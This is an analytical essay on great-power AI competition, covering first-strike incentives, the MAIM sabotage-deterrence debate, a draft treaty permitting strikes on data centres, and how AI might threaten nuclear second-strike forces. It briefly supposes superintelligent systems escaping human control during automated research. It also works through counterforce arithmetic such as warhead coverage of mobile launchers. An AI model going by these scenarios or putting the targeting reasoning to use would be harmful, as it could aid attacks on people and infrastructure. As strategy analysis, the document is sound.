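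### If the winner does not take everything

The case for a first strike depends heavily on the belief that the loser of the race ends up with almost nothing. Suppose the declining state in the commitment example could keep some share of the prize each year whatever its rival did. With a war cost of 2, attacking is worth 3, while peace is worth 1 this year plus nine times the share the state keeps afterwards. The state therefore prefers peace if that share is above about 22 per cent. If it were assured of 30 per cent, peace would be worth 3.7, and the rival's rise, however fast, would no longer be a reason for war.

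The RAND model of acceleration gives a similar result. The temptation to break away depends on *A* − *B*, the difference between the payoffs for coming first and second. If the second country gets 8 instead of 2, the gain from accelerating against a cautious rival falls from 2 to 0.5, and a much smaller shared danger makes mutual caution stable. In the model of four worlds, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds for equal rivals, from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 5.9, so states pause at lower levels of danger.

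Tan's result is harder to remove. If the follower keeps a fifth of the prize, the threshold for deploying first in the earlier example rises from 20 to 33, and if it keeps two-fifths, to 100, which gives each state much less reason to hurry. But the size of the catastrophe still does not affect the threshold, because it cancels out when both states share the danger and the rival is certain to deploy. The suicide region closes only when the follower's share reaches about 45 per cent. Tan also considers requiring the first state to deploy to put up a deposit, which it would forfeit if it skipped independent safety certification. To close the region completely, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which he concedes nobody could pay.

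In Root's basic model, mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium even without a decisive weapon. Adding such "wonder weapons" only strengthens the incentive to sabotage. States might therefore sabotage each other's projects over ordinary economic and military advantage, though it is harder to see why they would risk a nuclear war over it.

The winner-takes-all assumption is disputed. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. Espionage might also let a rival catch up quickly. Patell and Guest point out that if a trailing state expects the leader's advantage to be temporary, promises of restraint need to hold only until it catches up. In the same collection as Brundage's essay, James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons will keep protecting a state that falls behind.

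Tan's preferred remedy is a "windfall clause", a treaty under which the winner would hand over part of its gains after AGI arrives. By then nobody could make the winner comply, and Fearon's original argument explains why a frightened rival would not rely on such a promise. A share that the loser could defend with its own forces would not depend on the winner keeping its promise.

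## The view that threats of sabotage can keep the peace

A state may decide not to seek a decisive lead in AI if it can foresee that its rivals would have good reason to attack before it succeeded. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang developed this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They described a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They thought this standoff was already taking shape and that governments should try to make it safer.

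### Why a rival's success and its failure both threaten others

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a government has two reasons to fear a rival that is close to superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may develop weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, and could then dominate the others. If it loses control, the system may endanger all countries, including its own. Both outcomes threaten the government, so it has a motive to stop the project even if it can't tell which is likelier.

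The second danger is that a rival might cause a catastrophe by accident. This could happen even if the rival could prove it would share its gains, so solving the commitment problem would remove only part of the motive for attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, add that a state's own allies would have reason to be alarmed. They think both dangers would be greatest during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. This could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one, with very little human supervision.

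The possible responses escalate from espionage and covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

Much of their advice concerns keeping such conflicts small. Governments should make clear to each other which steps they would take and in what order, which strategists call an escalation ladder. They should build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and give rivals enough access to see what the projects are doing. AI companies should protect their systems from terrorists and disloyal employees. The three considered protecting them from a superpower's spies less urgent and very hard. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay for TIME, Hendrycks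 and Schmidt also urged the United States to expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a stopgap. They hope it can hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can check on one another reliably enough to replace it with something more stable.

### Deliberate vulnerability

Under mutual assured destruction, an attacker may achieve all its aims and still lose its cities to the victim's surviving missiles. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment. MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, in which a state gives up a plan because it expects the plan to fail. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call it preemption, although most of the attacks they describe would be preventive in the usual sense.

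MAIM reverses Wohlstetter's prescription for protecting bombers, because denial works only if the rival can reach the project. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, because nuclear peace rested on the futility of a first strike, while MAIM makes readiness to strike first a standing policy. He proposes relying on restraint and resilience instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI infrastructure harder to disrupt.

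Leaving AI projects open to sabotage only partly reverses the advice of Wohlstetter and Schelling, who wanted to protect the weapons a state needs for retaliation. Schelling took the opposite view of anything that could disarm an enemy, such as the US Navy's search for Soviet submarines. If a superintelligence project is mainly a way of finding submarines, his reasoning suggests that both sides are safer when it stays weak. But the same data centre may also design drugs, run a bank's software and defend the country's networks, so a government that leaves it exposed for the sake of stability exposes all of those too.

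Mutual vulnerability also may not last. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which discusses MAIM as one of several possible futures, each side would need to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it to sustain that vulnerability. Governments could deliberately strengthen both abilities, but they could also lose them. *Against racing to AGI* argues that MAIM would slow both sides, whereas a race would speed them up, but warns that better surveillance and security may make covert sabotage impossible. Deterrence would then rest entirely on the threat of missile attack, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

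### What deters the saboteur

If sabotage were safe and easy, states would use it against every ambitious rival, including those doing nothing dangerous. The AI project can't deter saboteurs itself, because it is open to attack by design. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney names fear of escalation as a main reason why China might hold back from attacking American projects, especially if Washington had publicly promised a severe response. A country's armed forces, including its nuclear weapons, therefore protect its vulnerable data centres.

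A rough calculation shows how finely balanced this has to be. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's project will end in domination or disaster, *L* the loss if it does, and *s* the share of that danger an attack would remove. Let *e* be the expected cost of whatever the victim does in return. Sabotage is worthwhile when *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *e*, or

*p* > *e*/(*s* × *L*).

Suppose *L* is 100 and a cyberattack would remove half the danger. If *e* is 3, a government would attack any project with more than a 6 per cent chance of ending badly. If *e* is 60, the threshold is above 100 per cent, so the government would never attack, and a rival that knew this could ignore the threat of sabotage. MAIM works only when *e* is between these extremes, where fear of retaliation deters attacks on ordinary AI research but not on a bid for dominance.

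The same calculation shows what happens when a state hardens its data centres. The values below are invented, with *L* still at 100.

| Attack | Share of the danger removed | Expected cost of retaliation | Worth making if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on an exposed project | 0.5 | 15 | 0.30 |
| Cyberattack on a hardened project | 0.25 | 15 | 0.60 |
| Missile strike on either | 0.9 | 45 | 0.50 |

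A government that puts *p* at 0.4 would launch a cyberattack on the exposed project but not on the hardened one, so Wohlstetter's advice to protect the target works here. A government that puts *p* at 0.55 would also choose a cyberattack if the project were exposed, since it would gain 12.5 from that and only 4.5 from a missile strike. If the project were hardened, the cyberattack would no longer be worth making, but the missile strike still would. Hardening therefore deters a moderately worried rival but pushes a very frightened one towards a more violent attack. Supporters of MAIM have the frightened rival in mind. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting the leading projects or stealing their models.

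Delaney therefore finds that the practical advice depends on whether one wants MAIM to succeed. Someone who does should favour remote data centres and security below the highest level, and should want China to worry more about an American race. Someone who would rather the United States race ahead should want hardened sites, AI training spread over many places and a firm promise to retaliate. Research on how to verify an agreement is useful in both cases.

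### Whether the threat would stop anyone

Eight days after the MAIM paper came out, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that the threat would not be credible. As Mazarr later put it, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can already sabotage the most advanced AI projects. They say that these projects use enormous data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground, that the companies running them have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The RAND analysts are talking about disabling a country's whole AI industry, while Hendrycks and Khoja are talking about disrupting its leading projects.

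Rehman and colleagues also pointed out that a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if the sabotage succeeded, so it may as well pursue the project. Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this weakness, because a country that refrains from attacking keeps its cities.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reaches a similar conclusion more systematically. MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing it, and other states must be able to monitor it and explain clearly where it lies. The deterring state must have the capability and the will to respond. The response must harm the other side more than crossing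 the line would benefit it, and that side's leaders must care about harms and benefits.

His doubts about the red line mostly concern what rivals can observe, as does the objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He also doubts that sabotage can do enough damage. In the war games he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects covertly. This slowed both sides, but espionage, cyberwarfare and even bombing never halted AI development. He admits that the sample is small.

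Delay may not be enough to deter a state from pursuing superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the state, giving up is worth 0, and an attempt reduces the state's payoff by 10 whether or not it succeeds. If sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project for good, the attempt is still worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Sabotage alone deters the state only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. If the chance is only 50 per cent, the rival would have to add a punishment that reduces the payoff by more than 40, which would probably mean attacking something other than the AI project. Abecassis fears this shift from denial to punishment, which he considers much more likely to escalate.

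He also notes in MAIM's favour that governments often dislike risk, so one that faced a high chance of losing a huge investment or starting a war might hold back even where a calculation like this favoured going ahead. On the other hand, a government that expects its rival to race may expect giving up to bring subjugation rather than a payoff of 0, which makes even a poor chance of success attractive.

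Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. If rivals tie their threats to the riskiest methods, especially fully automated research, that state has a reason to choose safer ones. It must also divert money from research to protection. If it ignores repeated warnings and refuses inspections, other governments learn that its intentions are hostile and can consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps".

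The first two points are sound, but they describe slowing the race rather than deterring it. The last is weaker because a state planning to dominate the world would protect its data centres, but so would any state that expected sabotage, and under MAIM every state expects it. Other states learn little from a refusal of inspections if honest governments also have commercial and military secrets to protect. Patell and Guest found a similar problem with costly signals, where aggressive and restrained states have reason to behave the same way.

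Anonymous attacks make the signals even harder to read. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney objected that MAIM does not work like mutual assured destruction, partly because a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage discourages a project whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. That is true of denial, but they also want early attacks to show a rival that it has gone too far, and an attack can't do that if the victim blames a software fault or the wrong country.

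### When one side acts without knowing

Some critics make the more basic objection that MAIM has no stable equilibrium, that is, no pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone. Under mutual assured destruction, each side does best to hold back if the other does. But the prize in an AI race may be so large that a state prefers to pursue it even when its rival holds back.

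A small game shows when the objection holds. One state chooses between racing and restraint, and the other chooses between waiting and sabotage, which always works. The payoffs are invented, with the first state's listed first.

| | Rival waits | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| State races | 10, −10 | −2, −1 |
| State shows restraint | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

If the rival can't tell which choice the state has made, no fixed pair of choices is stable. If the rival waits, the state prefers to race. If the state races, the rival prefers to sabotage. But if the rival will sabotage anyway, the state does better to show restraint, and the rival then has no reason to sabotage. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random. The state races 10 per cent of the time and the rival sabotages about 91 per cent of the time, so nine out of ten acts of sabotage hit a state that was showing restraint.

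If the rival can see what the state has done before deciding whether to sabotage its project, the instability disappears. The rival will sabotage the project only if the state races, so the state gets −2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The objection therefore applies to MAIM when governments act on guesses, but not when they can see clearly and act in time.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected the threat of attack to give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something easier to watch, but this would mean attacking harmless AI projects or targets outside AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think espionage can substitute for inspections at first. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on foreign technology, and military hackers prepare attacks on it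 even when there is no crisis. Deterrence could start from those abilities and develop into formal inspections as governments came to see the benefit. Inspections could plausibly arise this way, but the most dangerous period would come first, when governments have the means to attack and know least about what they would be attacking.

Rehman and colleagues were most worried about this period, when each side would study the other's projects with growing suspicion. Mazarr quotes their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also noted that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to prevent the attack. The leading state would therefore have reason to rush once it suspected that sabotage was coming, and its rival would have reason to strike before the rush began. Exposed bombers created the same kind of use-or-lose pressure in the 1950s, and under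 MAIM both sides would keep their AI projects exposed.

### Whether the doctrine adds to the danger

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that many of these complaints are about the AI race rather than MAIM. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make states nervous even if no one had written about MAIM, they say, and clear warnings, graduated responses and inspections should make states less nervous. The RAND commentary called the threat to sabotage another country's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act, that governments could consider it an act of war, and that sabotage in response is self-defence. They expect international norms to adapt, as norms did to nuclear deterrence, an idea that would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

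The argument that MAIM only tidies up an existing danger depends on whether states would attack each other's projects anyway. Delaney separates this prediction from the recommendation that governments should encourage MAIM, and breaks the prediction into three steps:

- China comes to expect that it would be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence (about 70 per cent likely, in his judgement).
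- If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- If it does, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these figures gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as its proponents predict. The same figures imply about a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. They are one researcher's guesses, and the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to fight. If the two governments would otherwise have left each other's data centres alone, a public doctrine of sabotage could create a new danger. It could also lead a government that had never considered such an attack to prepare for one.

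Hendrycks has not always described MAIM in the same way. In a TIME essay, he and Schmidt wrote that the United States must make clear that a rival's destabilising project "will provoke retaliation". Six months later, he and Khoja wrote that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. The two statements are compatible if "retaliation" in the first means a response to the project itself. A foreign government reading both might still be unsure whether it was being warned of a failed training run or of something much worse.

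Even someone who accepts the prediction may reject the recommendation. Delaney points out that the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without a long delay, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain without a pause may accept some missile strikes to get one, while someone who thinks safety research is going well will not accept them.

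### A ban with published rules

MIRI's researchers belong to the first group and want a treaty backed by the threat of force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, argued in TIME in 2023 for a moratorium whose members would be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues turned the idea into a draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would eventually cover every country.

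The ban would take effect long before superintelligence. It would prohibit anyone from training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, less than some leading models of 2025 required, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research, because better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need less than 1/200 of that in five years, and inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers.

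Members would enforce the ban first through diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, or in an emergency, *Article XII* would permit "Protective Actions", which could include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The article's text is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing for such a ban. It requires a state to have credible evidence of a violation and to take only necessary and proportionate action. The state may not use the action to seize territory or change a government, and it must publicly explain what it is attacking and what would make it stop. In return, the other members promise not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action or treat it as a provocation.

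In MAIM, a government that gives up a dangerous project has no guarantee that its rival will do the same or stop threatening it. A member of the treaty, by contrast, knows that the ban also applies to the states enforcing it and that staying below the published limits should keep it safe from attack. Crossing those limits invites an attack, but they are set well short of a decisive advantage, so rivals have time to try milder measures first. Abecassis had recommended such early red lines in his critique of MAIM.

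The draft also deals with the commitment problem differently. It tries to prevent any state from becoming so powerful that the others would have to rely on it to keep promises it made when it was weak. Members still have to trust one another not to leave and race. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a one-year notice period for withdrawal, during which the other members could remove the departing state's means of building superintelligence. This would be hard to do if the departing state were a superpower.

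Much depends on how quickly such a state could break out. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world destroyed its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, even though this would shorten the warning time.

The promise not to retaliate makes the threat of sabotage more believable, but it also makes a government more likely to attack on thin evidence. In the earlier calculation, the promise lowers *e*, the loss a government expects from attacking. If *e* falls from 15 to 5, a cyberattack on an exposed project becomes worthwhile at a 10 per cent chance of disaster instead of 30. The requirements of evidence and proportion are meant to prevent attacks on thin evidence, and the treaty's Executive Council would review each action afterwards.

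But the council begins with only two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. If one suspected the other, the suspect could veto an inspection of its own site and block any finding against it. The accuser could learn something from the veto and from its own spies, but it would still have to decide alone whether to attack, much as it would under MAIM. The published rules work best when the two powers agree and the violator is a third party.

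MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the proposed agreement to wartime alliances between enemies, such as the Western powers' alliance with the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. MIRI argues that some governments and companies will find the prize too tempting for any threat to deter them, so the coalition must be able to make superintelligence impossible to build. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such an agreement, and propose building up to it in stages.

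Article XII also allows action against countries that never join the agreement. A nuclear-armed state outside it would have made no promise to hold back, and an attack on its data centres would carry the same risk of retaliation as before.

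## The view that nuclear weapons still protect the side that falls behind

James Fearon, whose 1995 article explained why a rising state cannot secure peace with promises, doubts that a nuclear-armed state would be at the winner's mercy if it lost the AI race. Much of the case for attacking a rival's AI project rests on the belief that any loser would be. In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a September 2025 essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that invading a state that can still destroy some of the invader's cities is dangerous, even for an attacker with swarms of AI-guided drones. He uses "AGI" loosely, for anything from current models to superintelligence, because people have predicted a military revolution from all of them.

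### Wrestling matches and auctions

Before 1945 an army usually had to defeat the enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Nuclear missiles can destroy the cities without first defeating the army, so the size of a country's forces and economy matters less. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half the population of South Korea and 7 per cent of the population of the United States. In an earlier age a determined great power could have conquered it unless another great power prevented it. Today the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, yet it cannot safely invade, and it has failed to make the Kim family give up its weapons programme.

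North Korea is an imperfect example because its nuclear weapons may not be all that protects it. Seoul lies within easy reach of the North's conventional missiles, as Fearon notes, and nobody conquered North Korea in the half-century between the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006.

Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the larger, stronger or more skilful side wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side willing to accept more risk prevails. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as its strength.

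Invented figures can illustrate the auction. Suppose either side would lose 100 in a nuclear war. A government that would lose *v* by backing down will stand firm as long as the risk of nuclear war is below *v*/100. A regime facing overthrow might put *v* at 90 and accept a risk of up to 90 per cent, while a superpower that would merely like the regime gone might put *v* at 5 and stop at 5 per cent. The quality of either side's drones does not affect these limits. Drones would matter more in a dispute over land that neither side would risk nuclear war for, and Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize such territory. He also thinks AI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

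If Fearon is right, a state that is falling behind has much less reason for preventive war. In the earlier calculation, a government that expected to lose 30 from such a war and 100 from domination did better to attack once the chance of domination passed 30 per cent. If its own nuclear weapons would limit the loss from domination to 40, that threshold rises to 75 per cent. Tan's model starts from the opposite premise, that the first state to reach AGI will dominate in every field and no second strike will be credible.

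Fearon concludes that the fear of coming second justifies neither an intensive arms race nor a preemptive attack. He says he has no considered view on the danger that AI systems might act on their own. His argument therefore does not remove the other motive for sabotage, the fear that a rival will cause a catastrophe by accident.

### What a disarming attack would involve

This view assumes that the side that falls behind can still retaliate. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy examined that assumption in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", and on the 80,000 Hours podcast. An attacker could prevent retaliation by destroying its rival's entire nuclear arsenal at once (what strategists call a "splendid first strike"), cutting the links between the rival's leaders and their forces, or building defences good enough to stop whatever the rival fired back.

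Doubts about whether nuclear forces would survive an attack are older than the AGI debate. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that computers had already made these forces much more vulnerable to counterforce attacks, which target an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. States had protected their weapons by hardening and hiding them, but more accurate missiles now made hardened shelters easier to destroy, and better remote sensing made hidden weapons easier to find.

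In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale argues in detail that AI could complete this change. His scenario is set in the mid-2030s and does not require superintelligence. AI does most programming and office work, so states can cheaply design and produce satellites, sensors and interceptors that they already know how to build but cannot now afford in sufficient numbers. The attacker strikes by surprise in peacetime, when bombers are on their airfields, mobile launchers are in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. It therefore has to search for only a few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from orbit or from submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while the victim's leaders would need more than 15 to assess the warning and order a launch. In a shorter article, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale writes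 that such an attack could begin and end a great-power war within hours.

Pimpale judges only what is technically possible, not whether a government would do it. The scenario resembles the one that worried Wohlstetter in the 1950s, with valuable weapons kept where the enemy expects them. The obvious remedy is to keep more submarines at sea and more launchers on the road. That costs money and makes accidents more likely, but it does not require AI as good as the attacker's.

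### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mainly listen for them in a vast, noisy ocean. AI might help find them by combining faint traces from instruments such as sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar that picks up surface ripples. An article published by City St George's, a London university, in September 2025 predicted that networks of drones using such sensors would make it harder for even the quietest submarine to stay hidden. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) had already judged that submarines' advantages in deterring a nuclear attack were "likely to evaporate".

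More recent studies mostly disagree. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Better software cannot fully make up for quieter submarines and a noisier ocean, because a detector sensitive enough to notice a very quiet submarine will also raise many false alarms. Nuclear submarines already hear one another so poorly that they sometimes collide. The defender can make detection even harder by jamming sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

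Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies in this debate and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection. He expected gradual improvement and thought a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) likewise concluded that physics, for now, keeps the seas far from transparent.

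American missile submarines are safer than Russian or Chinese ones because they can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect and leave from ports near American allies, so they tend to stay in "bastions", home waters guarded by ships, aircraft and mines. Stefanick thinks new sensors will help defend these waters before they help an attacker search distant ones. He also notes that the United States had 96 attack submarines in 1985, when it planned to hunt Soviet missile submarines in their bastions, and only 50 in 2022. Even so, China could rely less on its submarines if it fell behind than the United States could. China is trying to change this with an undersea expansion that Horowitz (2026), in *Testimony Prepared for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, described as arguably the most consequential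 since the Cold War.

Fearon passes on a suggestion that states could put missile submarines in large lakes if the oceans did become transparent. An enemy's submarine hunters could not easily reach Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai.

### Mobile missiles

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which hide under bridges and in tunnels and move at night or under cloud cover. AI has a more obvious use in finding these trucks, because satellites and listening posts collect more data than human analysts can read. Military parades supply pictures of the launchers for training the software. Winter-Levy points out that an attacker does not need a launcher's exact position, because it can cover a small area with nuclear warheads.

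An attacker that strikes sooner after sighting a mobile launcher needs far fewer warheads to destroy it. In an invented example, a launcher travels at 60 kilometres an hour and a warhead destroys any launcher within 5 kilometres. If 30 minutes pass between the last sighting and the explosion, the launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, and covering that circle takes at least 36 warheads. If AI cuts the delay to 10 minutes, it takes at least four. Doubling the launcher's speed would raise that to 16, and adding three convincing dummies for each real launcher would raise it to 64.

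Besides using dummies and faster trucks, a state can hang netting over roads, dig tunnels or, in a crisis, attack the satellites. Most of these measures are cheap and need no advanced technology. War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that mobile launchers are hard to hit. American-led forces controlled the air but still struggled to find Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. That war was 35 years ago, however, and satellites and software have changed greatly since.

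### Command networks

An attacker might block the order to fire the weapons rather than attack the weapons themselves. The American command system consists of more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy thinks AI-assisted hacking is the most plausible threat to such networks and the hardest to assess, since vulnerabilities almost certainly exist already. A successful intrusion could blind the warning system or delay orders, giving the attacker time to destroy the weapons. An intrusion alone would not be enough, because the victim would eventually restore the links.

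Fearon proposes isolating these networks more strictly from all others and protecting messages with tables of random codes printed on paper. No advance in mathematics will break a code that is truly random and used only once, although a spy could still copy the table. States also keep duplicate links that run on different software, and some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. An intruder has to stay inside the network until the day of the attack, and a victim that discovered the intrusion might mistake it for the start of a nuclear strike. *On the Precipice* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes an overdue modernisation of the American system. New equipment could remove old weaknesses but could also introduce new ones.

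Some states have arranged to retaliate even if their leaders are dead. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the captain opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation automatically. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reviews the debate over automating retaliation and quotes two American analysts who thought the United States might need an AI version. Such a system would make an attack on the command network pointless, but a false alarm could start a war without anyone ordering it. The Soviet Union also used a computer program, VRYAN, to assess the risk of an American first strike, and put nuclear forces on higher readiness in 1983 because of a NATO exercise.

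### Missile defence

Pimpale considers missile defence the key to the scheme, because good defences let a first strike succeed even if it misses some of the enemy's weapons. AI could help predict a missile's path and tell warheads from decoys. It could also help engineers design lighter, cheaper interceptors.

By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each warhead and each failed independently, it could engage 11 warheads and would have about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all. A single missile carrying one warhead and ten convincing decoys would use up the stock. One surviving submarine could carry up to 200 warheads. Pimpale thinks AI could make it affordable to build thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 more in orbit.

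Winter-Levy writes that a missile defense system under discussion in the United States might take 20 years and cost $3.5 trillion, and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Decoys usually cost less than interceptors. A state can also fire many missiles at once, use hypersonic missiles that change course in flight, or falsify its own missile tests so that an AI system monitoring them learns from false data.

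The state that falls behind can also bypass its rival's missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross thousands of miles of ocean, partly because of worries about American missile defence. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance. He compares this to the drug trade and to the drones that Ukraine smuggled deep into Russia to attack airfields. Hidden bombs might preserve deterrence, but they would make a crisis less stable. A government that found one would have reason to think an attack was under way, and the state that planted it would have reason to detonate the rest before they were found.

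According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the United States and the Soviet Union both recognised that missile defences could upset mutual deterrence, and in 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to limit such defences. The United States later withdrew.

### Trusting an attack that nobody can rehearse

Suppose an attacker has to destroy 100 separate targets. If it has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one and the chances are independent, it has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. To raise that above 90 per cent, it needs a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each target. However, the chances are unlikely to be independent, because the same software might find every submarine or, because of one false assumption, miss them all.

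In *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist doubts that AI can produce the necessary picture of the enemy's forces. The difficulty is sensor fusion, which means combining reports from many instruments and deciding which refer to the same object. If two satellites each see 20 vehicles, there are more than two billion billion ways to pair the sightings. A good program can find the best match without trying them all. With three or more sets of sightings, however, no known method is both fast and certain to find the best match in every case, and each decoy adds to the work. According to Fearon, Geist argues from results in theoretical computer science that this problem may be intractable even for a quantum computer.

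This claim is stronger than Fearon's case needs, and Winter-Levy is not sure he would go so far. A problem that is intractable in general can still have good approximate solutions in most practical cases. The limit on information is harder to overcome, since no amount of computing can recover a signal that never reached a sensor. AI can also help the side that is hiding. A review in Insight Turkey describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which use deepfakes, false signals and radar deception to exploit an opponent's blind spots.

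Even a sound plan would be hard to trust, because nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on every nuclear weapon in another country. The attacker would have to rely on simulations built from incomplete knowledge of a secret arsenal. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty.

The attacker can test some parts of a disarming strike in advance. A navy can follow submarines for months without firing and check its tracks when they return to port. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy became good at following Soviet submarines, many of which had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Years of accurate tracking could reasonably persuade a government that it could find the enemy's submarines when it needed to. But the government would still have no experience of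 destroying submarines, launchers and silos within the same few minutes while the enemy tried to stop it.

### Which side would adapt faster

The defender has a countermeasure for nearly every threat but may not have time to use it. Winter-Levy describes a race between one state trying to turn progress in AI into a military advantage and other states trying to protect their weapons. Some of the times below are published estimates, and the rest are rough judgements.

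| Attacker's task | Time needed | Defender's answer | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track submarines across the ocean | At least 20 years, by Stefanick's estimate | Decoys, jamming and guarded home waters; later, new submarines | Russia and China already use guarded waters; a new class takes more than a decade |
| Find mobile launchers | Perhaps months, if better software can use existing satellite data | Dispersal, netting and dummies; later, tunnels | Days to disperse; months or years to build |
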